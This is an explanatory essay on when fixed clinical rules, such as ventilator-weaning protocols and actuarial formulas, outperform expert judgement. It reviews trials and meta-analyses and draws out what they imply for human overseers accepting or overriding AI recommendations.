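# When fixed decision rules beat expert judgement, and what this means for human oversight of AI recommendations

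## What does it mean to set a rule against an expert?

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns stated information into a prediction or a decision the same way each time. Examples include a credit score and a hospital checklist that tells a nurse when to test whether a patient can breathe alone. In expert judgement, a trained person weighs the case and decides without a fixed procedure. Hospitals have compared the two unusually directly in intensive care. For about thirty years, they have run trials in which some patients come off the ventilator by a protocol, a written clinical rule for what to check and what to do next, while others come off when their doctors think best. The results are mixed, and the reasons they differ bear on the newer problem of what happens when an AI system recommends a decision and a person, the overseer, may accept or reject it.

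### One patient on a ventilator

A hypothetical 62-year-old man has pneumonia and can't take in enough oxygen. Doctors pass a tube through his mouth into his windpipe and connect it to a ventilator, a machine that pushes oxygen-enriched air into his lungs and lets carbon dioxide out. They give him sedatives to make the tube bearable. The ventilator keeps him alive while antibiotics treat the pneumonia. Someone has to recognise when he no longer needs it.

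Weaning means reducing and ending a patient's dependence on a ventilator. Taking the breathing tube out is extubation, and having to put it back is reintubation. The word "weaning" suggests a slow tapering of support, but *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation* (Patel, 2026) advises against that. It recommends that staff find and remove the cause of the patient's breathing failure, then test each day whether he can breathe without help.

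Every extra day on a ventilator carries risks. *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Critically Ill Patients* (Ha, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a Korean guideline, lists lung injury from the ventilator, pneumonia, a weakened diaphragm and higher hospital mortality. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, starts to waste after about 18 hours on a ventilator, according to *Overnight extubation and risk of extubation failure* (2025), a review of children's intensive care. So a patient kept on the ventilator too long may lose some of the strength needed to breathe without it.

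Taking the tube out too early is also dangerous. *The Decision to Extubate in the Intensive Care Unit* (Thille, Richard and Brochard, 2013) reports that extubation fails in 10% to 20% of patients, and that between a quarter and a half of those patients die. These deaths are partly due to how ill the patients already were, though the review also finds some evidence that the failure itself does harm.

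In practice, delays in weaning patients from ventilators are common. *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries* (Pham, Heunks and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,869 patients in 481 units. The median patient waited one day between meeting basic criteria for weaning and the first attempt at separation from the ventilator. Of the 4,523 patients who had an attempt, 1,013 waited five days or more. Delay was associated with failure to wean, but the study was observational, and doctors may have waited longer with patients they had good reason to worry about.

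Patients who pull out their own breathing tubes provide a cruder check. *Risk factors and outcomes after unplanned extubations on the ICU* (de Groot, Dekkers and colleagues, 2011) recorded 74 such events in a Dutch hospital. In 39 of them the patient did not need the tube back, and only one of those patients died in hospital. Of the 35 who did need it back, 13 died. Patients alert enough to grab a tube are more likely than most to be ready to breathe without it, so this does not show that half of all ventilated patients are waiting needlessly. It does show that some are, even in a unit that already had a weaning protocol.

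Ha and colleagues suggest that good doctors can be late to wean patients because a specialist cannot stay at one bed, so the timing depends on the specialist's schedule. Stable patients who only need to come off the machine also have to wait while doctors attend to patients who are deteriorating quickly.

### The steps of a weaning protocol

*A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation* (Krishnan, Moore and colleagues, 2004) tested a typical protocol at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. We can apply its steps to the man with pneumonia.

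Each morning a nurse or respiratory therapist runs a short checklist called a readiness screen. It covers the patient's blood oxygen level, his heart rate, the percentage of oxygen in the air the ventilator supplies (the cut-off is 50%; ordinary air has 21%), and the pressure the machine must hold in his lungs between breaths. Staff also check that he can cough and gag and that he responds to an unpleasant stimulus. On day three he still needs 60% oxygen, so he fails and stays on the ventilator until the next screen.

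On day four he passes, and the therapist measures how he breathes with little help. People who cannot cope alone tend to take fast, shallow breaths, so the protocol uses a ratio:

breathing rate (breaths per minute) ÷ volume of one breath (litres)

The patient takes 32 breaths a minute of 0.28 litres each. Dividing the rate by the volume gives 114, which is above the threshold of 105. On day five he takes 24 breaths a minute of 0.40 litres each, a ratio of 60, and goes on to a breathing trial.

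In the breathing trial, the patient does the work of breathing himself under supervision. The trial lasted an hour at Johns Hopkins, and the usual range is 30 minutes to two hours (Ha et al.). The ventilator supplies only a low, steady pressure, with a little extra help if the tube is narrow. Staff stop the trial and return him to full support if his heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute and stays there, his blood pressure drops or swings, his oxygen falls too far, or he has chest pain or marked distress. If he fails, he rests until the next morning. If he lasts the hour, staff tell the doctors.

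Extubation, or removing the breathing tube, remains a separate decision. A patient's lungs can work while he is still too drowsy to keep his throat clear, so Patel wants a check of alertness, protective airway reflexes, and whether the airway is open. Even so, about 10% of patients who pass a breathing trial and have the tube removed need it again, according to *Clinical predictors of extubation failure in postoperative critically ill patients* (2025).

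The threshold of 105 is less certain than it looks. The ratio comes from Yang and Tobin's *A prospective study of indexes predicting the outcome of trials of weaning* (1991), which chose the best threshold in 36 patients and then tested it in 64 others. Its sensitivity was 0.97 and its specificity 0.64, meaning that it passed 97% of the patients who went on to wean successfully, but also 36% of those who went on to fail. Several later studies that Ha and colleagues reviewed support thresholds between 57 and 80. A lower threshold would stop more of the patients who are going to fail, but it would also hold back more who would have been fine. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and whoever writes the rule settles it in advance for all patients.

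*AARC Clinical Practice Guideline* (Roberts, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), written for the American Association for Respiratory Care, suggests that staff need not calculate the ratio to decide who is ready for a breathing trial. It does suggest a standard assessment before noon every day, though it rates the evidence for this as very weak. The guideline thus separates two functions of a protocol, setting a cut-off and making sure that somebody checks the patient. A protocol could help a patient by ensuring that check even if its cut-off were no better than a doctor's judgement.

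### Four ways to divide the decision

"Protocol versus clinician" can describe at least four ways of dividing the work between the two. The easiest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens to the man with pneumonia on day five if his doctor is busy with an emergency and does nothing.

| Arrangement | Day five, if the doctor does nothing | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The expert decides alone | No screen takes place; he stays on the ventilator | Order any step at any time |
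| The rule prompts and the expert decides | His passed screen goes into the chart; he stays on the ventilator | Approve the next step, or not |
| The rule decides unless the expert objects | The breathing trial starts | Stop it |
| The rule decides alone | The next step happens | Nothing, short of switching the system off |

If a doctor overlooks a prompt, nothing changes for the patient. Under a default, the rule decides unless the expert objects, so its decision takes effect even if the doctor isn't paying attention. The doctor can veto the rule in both cases, so the two can look alike in a written description.

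Real protocols often mix these arrangements from one step to the next. At Johns Hopkins, staff needed no doctor's order to begin a breathing trial, though a doctor could forbid the screen, so up to that point the rule applied unless a doctor objected. The staff then reported the result to the doctors, who could extubate on their own judgement whatever the protocol showed. The protocol in *Factors Predicting Ventilator Dependence in Patients with Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* instead required the attending physician to agree that the patient was ready before any breathing trial. In *The diaphragmatic electrical activity during spontaneous breathing trial* (2024), two experienced doctors decided on extubation after the patient had passed the trial.

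Very few trials have tested a rule that decides alone. Cochrane's *The usefulness of weaning protocols* (2014) reviews 17 trials that compared protocols with usual practice. Clinicians applied the protocol in 13 of them, and a computer reduced ventilator support automatically in the other four. These computers are closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and change the treatment themselves within limits that staff set. They come nearest to a rule without an expert. Most of the trials therefore compared clinicians who had a prompt or a default with clinicians who had neither.

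Engineers drew up a finer version of the same scale for aircraft and control rooms. *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. At higher levels, it suggests one option, acts if the user approves, or acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts with no human involved. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the standard advises designers to go no further than having the system suggest a preferred option. This advice assumes that, at least when the stakes are high, people do better when they choose freely than when they must step in to object. The assumption may be right, and trials can test it by comparing outcomes.

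### Overrides and the two ways to get them wrong

An override is an expert's decision to depart from what a rule or an AI recommends, whether or not that decision turns out to be right. Suppose a man with pneumonia passes every step of the rule for removing his breathing tube, but his doctor keeps the tube in because his cough has turned weak and wet. This override may save him from reintubation, or it may keep him intubated for two days longer than necessary.

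Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong; researchers often call this automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, trace both to trust that does not match what the system can do. Their main example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its satellite positioning signal failed, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the electronic chart, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. They had stopped checking the system, which the FAA standard classes as an error of omission, as distinct from accepting an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information.

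In intensive care, one of the two errors is easier to see than the other. If the protocol points to extubation and the doctor wrongly goes along with it, the mistake usually shows within a day. In *Reintubation in the ICU* (2026), an observational study of 180 patients, about four in five of the reintubations came in the first 24 hours. If the doctor wrongly refuses, the man stays on the ventilator and perhaps develops pneumonia again a few days later, and no one can say whether he would have breathed well without the tube. Doctors therefore get prompt, painful feedback about the first error and almost none about the second, so learning from experience would probably make them more cautious. This is an inference from how the feedback works, but it fits the long waits that Pham and colleagues recorded.

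### What a trial with a usual-care group measures

The same patient cannot both leave the ventilator on Tuesday and stay on it until Thursday, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients follow the protocol. The rest receive usual care, in which the unit's clinicians treat them as they see fit. With enough patients, the two groups start out alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so a later difference in days on the ventilator or in deaths is likely to come from the protocol. Some trials use a rougher method. Krishnan and colleagues sorted patients by odd and even hospital numbers, which works much like chance but lets staff know in advance which group a patient will join.

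The result always depends on both the protocol and the care it is compared with. Imagine a unit where patients stay on the ventilator for an average of two days after they become able to breathe alone. A protocol that cuts the wait to half a day saves a day and a half. In a unit where doctors already take patients off within half a day, the same protocol saves nothing, even though it is no worse a rule. Krishnan and colleagues write that a protocol may be unnecessary "if it merely codifies a set of behaviors that are already in use."

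Usual care can vary widely, as an example from a neighbouring field shows. The REDUSE trial tested a protocol for giving less fluid to patients with septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. White, Laupland and colleagues (2024), in *Trials and the importance of usual care*, compared its figures with records from 12 Australian units. Over three days, the trial's usual-care patients received a median of 9.76 litres and its protocol patients 6.01. The Australian patients received 5.99 under routine care with no such protocol, so on this measure the trial's "new" treatment was already normal practice in those units. Cochrane lowered its confidence in the weaning evidence partly because the trial reports gave too little detail about usual care, and for many of the trials a reader cannot tell what the protocol was compared with.

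When doctors override a rule during a trial, researchers normally still count each patient in their assigned group, because dropping the exceptions would upset the balance created by random assignment. The man with pneumonia still counts as a protocol patient even if a doctor takes him off the protocol on day four. The trial therefore measures the rule together with doctors' overrides.

### The question for AI

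The four arrangements stay the same if we replace the protocol with an AI system that reads the same monitors and recommends extubation. The most important question for oversight is still whether the expert's power to overrule the AI helps the patient.

A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Say the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer rejects a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. If there are only two options, extubate or wait, then rejecting a wrong recommendation repairs an error and rejecting a right one creates an error. The power to overrule helps when

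*e* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C*

where *B* is the average benefit of a repaired error and *C* the average harm of a new one.

An overseer's power to veto an AI's advice can help when the AI is poor but do harm as it improves, unless the overseer also becomes more selective about using it. Suppose an AI advises on 100 patients, and the overseer catches 60% of its errors but also rejects 10% of its good advice. If the AI is wrong about 30 patients, the overseer corrects 18 decisions and spoils seven. If it is wrong about only 10, the same overseer corrects six and spoils nine.

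*B* and *C* need not be equal, and for the man with pneumonia they are not. Stopping a premature extubation may spare him a reintubation with a substantial risk of death, while wrongly blocking a sound one may keep him on the ventilator another day. An overseer could therefore save lives even while spoiling more decisions than he or she repairs. If the AI's typical mistake is to keep patients waiting, a correct override may save only a day and a wrong one may lead to a reintubation, so an overseer could do harm even while repairing more decisions than he or she spoils.

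To directly measure the effect of letting experts overrule a system, a trial would need one group of experts who may overrule it and another who must follow it. The usual weaning trial lacks the second group. It compares doctors who have a rule but may overrule it with doctors who have no rule, so its result combines the effect of the rule with the effect of the overrides.

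## How often do statistical rules predict better than experts, and why?

Psychologists were comparing fixed rules with experts decades before hospitals wrote weaning protocols. They asked whether a trained professional or a formula predicts more accurately what will happen to a person, given the same facts. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called expert judgement "clinical" and prediction from past rates "statistical" or "actuarial", after the tables that insurers use to set prices. Unlike weaning trials, these studies measure only accuracy and do not show whether anyone fared better because of a prediction.

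### The early comparisons

The oldest comparison dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons and listed 21 facts about each, such as his crime, age and previous offences. Burgess's rule counted how many of the 21 were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

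Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The size of the count's advantage in predicting failure is uncertain, because Recht reports that one psychiatrist was correct for 51% of the men he expected to fail, the same rate as the count. But the count produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

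In a study published in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared university counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of a formula. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form on matters like hobbies and the books at home, and an interview with each student. The formula was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

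The gap was wider in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, a 30-item scale correctly classified 90% and the psychiatric staff 52%. Of the 139 who did not improve, the scale correctly classified 85% and the staff 49%. Grove and Meehl point out that many items on the scale were themselves impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day. The staff could evidently observe their patients well enough, but did worse at turning those observations into a forecast.

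Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them, once a statistical error in one study is corrected.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The best known on this question, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found rules about 10% more accurate on average. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research, and Recht reports how the results of their 48 comparisons split. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) looked at hiring and university admissions.

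| Review | Material | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 studies | 33% to 47% | The remainder | 6% to 16% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Kuncel and colleagues | 25 samples | 24 of 25, by any margin | Not counted separately | 1 of 25 |

The top row gives ranges because the results depend on how one does the analysis. In the version that Grove and Meehl describe, a method counted as better only if its lead was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. 64 studies favoured the rule, eight favoured the expert and 64 were roughly level. Grove and Meehl would credit the ties to the rule because it is usually cheaper. That argument is reasonable for parole forecasts but weaker where an expert has to be present anyway, such as a doctor in intensive care.

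In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had information the experts lacked. Years of training and experience made little or no difference to how the experts compared with the formula. Grove and Meehl hoped to find some field in which experts did better, but the eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these exceptions to chance and to the experts' additional information.

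Kuncel and colleagues measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that predictions are unrelated to outcomes and 1 means a perfect match. For job performance, the average was 0.44 when a formula combined the information and 0.28 when experts did. For students' grades it was 0.58 against 0.48, and for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, 0.47 against 0.46. Experts did better in only one sample, of 38 students, where ratings by teaching staff reached 0.74 against the formula's 0.54. Formulas tend to fit the sample they were derived from better than they fit new samples. The strictest correction for this removed the formulas' advantage on two of the five outcomes but did not put experts ahead on any.

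Some evidence from intensive care favours doctors over statistical rules. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 observational studies that compared predictions of death made in the first 24 hours after admission. It measured how likely each method was to give a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the seven studies that allowed the calculation, doctors scored 0.85 and the scoring systems 0.63. The doctors may have done better because they had met the patients and so knew more about them. Some of their forecasts may also have helped cause the deaths they predicted, because a team that expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment.

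The evidence from criminal justice is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that people sometimes match algorithms at predicting reoffending and sometimes do worse. It also describes a comparison in which recommendations from the PSA, a risk score for bail decisions, had higher error rates than decisions judges made without it. Across the whole literature, rules usually predict at least as well as experts, but not always, so a hospital or court would need to test its own rule against its own experts.

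### Why consistency is worth so much

Experts who see the same file twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) uses an experiment that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 to illustrate how this inconsistency makes judgements less accurate. Twenty-nine clinicians read the personality-test profiles of psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that estimated how much weight the clinician usually gave to each of the test's 11 scales. The formula contained no knowledge beyond these habits, but it applied them the same way every time. On new cases, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

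Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the lens model, a standard way of breaking an expert's accuracy into parts. If the expert's departures from his own usual weights carry no useful information, the model reduces to

expert's accuracy = *P* × *W* × *K*

All four quantities are correlations. *P* is how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the available facts. *W* is how closely a formula with the expert's usual weights agrees with the best formula, and *K* is how closely the expert sticks to those weights from case to case.

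Suppose two unrelated facts have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the outcome. The best formula gives the stronger fact twice the weight and reaches a *P* of about 0.45. An expert who has learned exactly the right weights but applies them with a consistency of 0.8 reaches 0.45 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.36. A crude formula that weights both facts equally does better than the expert, even though its weights are wrong. Its predictions correlate at 0.95 with the best formula's and its consistency is perfect, so it reaches 0.45 × 0.95 × 1, or about 0.42.

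Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1979 that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are off, as long as none of them has the wrong sign. Neumann et al. (2021) give a simple example from selection, in which a test score, a grade and an interview rating are added together with equal weight. Burgess's count of favourable factors also weighted each factor equally. Grove and Meehl found that weights fitted to data gave the best results, but the loss from using equal weights can be small.

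The equation leaves out insight, such as when an interviewer gives one candidate's work history unusual weight because something in the conversation made it more telling. This inconsistency would improve accuracy if such hunches were generally right, but Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research found they added little or nothing. They conclude that people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. A hospital could therefore have a nurse rate the strength of a cough and use a formula to combine that rating with the other information.

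### Recht's derivation

Benjamin Recht has a more basic explanation. He argues that once people agree to judge predictions by their average success, the best method must be a statistical rule.

His argument starts with *N* people. Each has a set of data, *x*, and an outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the person recovers and 0 if not. A forecaster makes a prediction, *p*, for each person, and a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), fixed in advance, scores each prediction. The forecaster's result is the average score.

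Next, sort people into groups with identical data. Under Meehl's terms everyone in a group must get the same prediction, because nothing in the data separates them. Call the number of people in a group *n* and the share who recover *q*. The average score is then the sum, over all groups, of

(*n*/*N*) × [*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)]

The prediction for each group appears only in that group's term, so the forecaster can choose the best *p* for each group separately. Once the scoring function is fixed, the best *p* depends only on *q*, the group's recovery rate. Details of individual lives affect the prediction only where the data record them.

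If 80 of 100 patients with identical data recover, a forecaster who always predicts recovery is right 80 times. Another forecaster knows the recovery rate and tries to reflect it, predicting recovery for 80 patients picked at random and no recovery for the other 20. On average, 64 of the 80 predictions of recovery are correct, as are four of the 20 predictions of no recovery, for a total of 68. The second forecaster gets 12 fewer right, even though predicting some failures looks more realistic, because the forecaster can't tell which patients won't recover.

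Forecasters can also give probabilities. A common measure of their accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The best forecast to give everyone in this group is again the group's own rate, 80%, which produces an average score of 0.16. Forecasting 100% for everyone gives 0.20, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

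The choice of score can change which decision is best. Suppose these 100 patients are on ventilators, 80 would manage without the tube, and extubating someone too early does nine times as much harm as a needless day of waiting. Extubating them all produces 20 failures, or 180 units of harm. Keeping them all on the ventilator produces 80 needless days, or 80 units of harm, so waiting is better even though most of them are ready. If the two errors were equally harmful, extubating them all would be better. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that whoever chooses the measure has in effect already chosen the best action.

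The proof identifies the best rule in hindsight, when every group's rate is known. In practice, people building a rule have to estimate the rates from earlier cases, and often there are too few. Burgess's 21 factors, each either present or absent, allow more than two million combinations, but he had data on only 3,000 men. He could not estimate a rate for each combination, so he added the factors together and accepted some error. A badly estimated rule can therefore do worse than a good expert without contradicting the proof.

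### When the argument applies

Meehl restricted his claim to questions with a small number of possible outcomes, such as whether a patient will need the tube back within two days. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and diagnosis is often open-ended. The data must also be in a form a machine can read. In 1954 this requirement excluded most of what a hospital wrote down, but it excludes much less now that language models can process whole patient records.

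The derivation also assumes that both sides have the same information. In most of the studies the experts had more, yet they still rarely did better, which the derivation alone could not have predicted. This result suggests that the extra information helped little in those tasks, or that the experts' inconsistency cancelled out its benefit.

The future also has to resemble the past. Recht warns that populations change faster than people update their rules, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Before anyone builds a rule, Kahneman and Klein want confidence that the list of variables is adequate, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, and enough benefit to justify the expense. They also want people to keep checking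 how the rule performs and whether conditions have changed, though they note that operators grow less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. The evidence that experts combine facts poorly is an argument against letting them veto a rule's advice case by case, but not against having them monitor its record over hundreds of cases.

The last condition, which Recht objects to, is that success is measured on average. He calls the contest a "rigged game" because statistical rules are built to do well by that measure. A family doctor or a trial judge may weigh benefits that no one has recorded as an outcome, and the person affected by a decision cares about their own case, not the average. Recht accepts that rules are useful for clear multiple-choice questions, but he worries that institutions will force other decisions into that form because machines can then make them, and that professionals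 who defer to rules all day will lose their skill.

Changing the score answers part of the objection. The derivation allows some errors to count more than others, as the ventilator example showed, and a hospital that cares about distress or a family's wishes could try to measure those too. But some things will stay unmeasured, and a rule will ignore them however accurate it is. Comparing accuracy cannot settle whether those things should affect the decision.

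### Professor Glotz's broken leg

The dispute about individual cases is older than Meehl's book. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport attacked the idea that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, any one of them has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that each delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that the causes lie in his own life. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same argument about patients. He pointed out that doctors also choose treatments based on what they have seen happen before, and argued that they could not learn from earlier patients if every patient were truly unique.

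Meehl agreed that cases differ, and he supplied the best-known example against the statistical rules he favoured. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance close to zero. The table is wrong because it has no entry for broken legs. Researchers still use "broken leg" to mean a rare, decisive fact that a rule omits.

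In intensive care, a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the rule leaves out, might be an operation planned for the same afternoon. The patient meets every criterion in the protocol for extubation, but no sensible person would remove the tube when the surgeons would have to put it straight back.

An expert who is free to override the rule for real exceptions will also override it for imagined ones. Whether these overrides improve predictions overall depends on how many there are of each kind and how much each one matters. Meehl proposed recording each time a clinician claims that a patient is different, or claims to be surer than usual, and checking the claim against the outcome. In Meehl's words, "always the actuary will have the final word," so if such claims turn out to be right less often than the actuarial table, they should be ignored.

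This answers Allport's objection, because anyone who claims to predict individuals better can show it across many individuals, but it does not address Recht's point about unrecorded benefits, which a count of correct predictions also omits.

A little evidence of this kind comes from intensive care. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes for ICU patients* summarises a study in which doctors and nurses predicted survival and later functioning for 303 patients. Both groups were more accurate when they felt confident. Before letting a confident doctor overrule a protocol, though, a hospital would want to know whether confident doctors are more accurate than the protocol on the same patients.

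### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people who use it well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory.

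For experts to develop reliable intuition, their environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and they need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who met both conditions, could detect infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including some that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A rule based on the textbooks of the time would have left out those cues.

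Stock-picking fails the test of regularity because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasting also fails it, and experts in one 15-year study did no better than newspaper readers. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses cover tasks that are somewhat predictable, with cues that are real but weak. Rules do well on these tasks because statistical analysis picks up faint patterns that people miss, and the rule then uses them every time. Kahneman and Klein add that rules also outperform people in highly predictable work, where people's errors come mainly from occasional lapses of attention.

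Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He would have felt as sure of his intuition as the nurses did of theirs, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. It is safer to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

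One professional can pass this test for some judgements and fail it for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Doctors in intensive care, for example, get prompt feedback when they remove a breathing tube too early but almost none when they wait too long. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a doctor's judgement that a patient is not ready therefore deserves less trust than the same doctor's judgement that a patient is ready, even if the doctor feels equally sure of both. Doctors make the "not ready" judgement when they hold back a patient who has passed every step of a weaning protocol.

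## What did weaning protocols gain over doctors' usual practice?

One of the earliest trials of a weaning protocol found a large gain even though doctors kept every final decision. For this trial, reported in *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients*, Ely, Baker and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 300 adults in the medical and coronary intensive care units of a North Carolina hospital to a protocol or usual care. Each morning, a respiratory therapist screened every patient in both groups for readiness. The screen resembled the later one at Johns Hopkins, except that it included the ratio of breathing rate to breath volume, with the same threshold of 105. To pass, patients also had to be off continuous sedative infusions and need little or no drug support for their blood pressure.

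Under usual care, the screen led to no further steps. In the protocol group, patients who passed it had a two-hour breathing trial later that morning, and if a patient got through the trial, staff told the doctor aloud and in writing. Rubenfeld adds in *Weaning physicians from weaning* that an investigator also told the doctor in person, and said the patient had an 85% chance of managing without the ventilator for the next two days. The protocol therefore started the breathing trial by default but could only prompt extubation, since the doctor could still leave the tube in.

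Patients in the protocol group were sicker at the start but spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days under usual care. They came off the ventilator a median of one day after passing the screen, compared with three days under usual care. Their intensive care also cost less, at a median of $15,740 per patient against $20,890.

Complications occurred in 20% of the protocol group and 41% of the usual-care group, but this comparison somewhat overstates the protocol's benefit. The researchers counted reintubations, tubes that patients pulled out themselves, tracheostomies (openings cut in the neck for a longer-term tube) and stays of more than 21 days on the ventilator. The last of these is another measure of time on the ventilator, and doctors often choose a tracheostomy because they expect a long stay. Part of the difference therefore repeats the finding that patients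 in the protocol group came off the ventilator sooner.

The protocol did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care or in hospital, and about as many patients died in each group. This may seem surprising, because deaths rose with time on the ventilator. In *The prognostic significance of passing a daily screen of weaning parameters*, a later analysis of the same 300 patients, Ely, Baker and colleagues report that 33% of those ventilated for up to a week died, compared with 62% of those ventilated for 15 to 21 days. The relationship held after they adjusted for how ill the patients were, though such adjustments are never complete. The trial was also too small to settle whether the protocol affects deaths. With 150 patients in each group and about 40% of them dying, it had a good chance of detecting a difference in deaths only if that difference was around 16 percentage points or more.

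### Two further trials

In *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation* (1997), Kollef and colleagues gave nurses and respiratory therapists more of the work. The trial took place in four units of two teaching hospitals. Each unit had its own protocol. Some protocols used a breathing trial, others lowered the ventilator's support in steps, and all included criteria for extubation. In 2000 Marelich and colleagues published a trial from one medical unit and one surgical and trauma unit, where nurses and therapists screened patients twice a day and told the doctor when a patient had passed a breathing trial. *Use of weaning protocols for reducing duration of mechanical ventilation*, an earlier version of the Cochrane review, by Blackwood, Alderdice and colleagues, presents the results of all three trials side by side.

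| Trial | Patients | How the protocol ended | Typical time on the ventilator, protocol v usual care | Deaths in hospital, protocol v usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ely, 1996 | 300 | Staff told the doctor | 4.5 v 6 days | 38% v 40% |
| Kollef, 1997 | 357 | Criteria for extubation | 35 v 44 hours | 22% v 24% |
| Marelich, 2000 | 335 | Staff told the doctor | About 67 v 122 hours | 10% v 6% |

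Kollef's result is the least secure of the three. If the protocol had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have arisen about 6% of the time according to one standard test and about 2% according to another. Most of the hours saved came from patients with long stays. A quarter of the usual-care patients spent more than 209 hours on the ventilator, while a quarter of the protocol group spent more than 114 hours.

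In Marelich's trial, the protocol reduced time on the ventilator by about 45%, with 28% at the low end of the estimate. More patients died in the protocol group (17, compared with 10 under usual care), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the pooled trials found

In 2014, Cochrane combined 17 trials with 2,434 patients and found that protocols cut time on the ventilator by 26% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%). This figure comes from the 14 trials that reported total time, and it compares geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long cases. For three patients ventilated for one, two and 32 days, the ordinary average is almost 12 days, but the geometric mean is four.

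*Protocolized versus non-protocolized weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Blackwood, Burns and colleagues, 2014) converts the percentage into hours. If patients typically spend 96 hours on the ventilator under usual care, they would spend about 71 with a protocol. Weaning itself would fall from 24 hours to seven, though results for weaning time varied so widely between trials that the true reduction might be only about an hour, according to the report. Time in intensive care would fall from eight days to seven.

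The trials also disagreed about total time on the ventilator. Reviewers measure such disagreement with a statistic called *I*-squared. They first calculate *Q*, which adds up how far each trial's result lies from the pooled result, giving more weight to the more precise trials. If chance were the only reason for the differences, *Q* would on average equal the number of trials minus one. *I*-squared is the share of *Q* above that level:

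*I*² = (*Q* − (number of trials − 1)) ÷ *Q*

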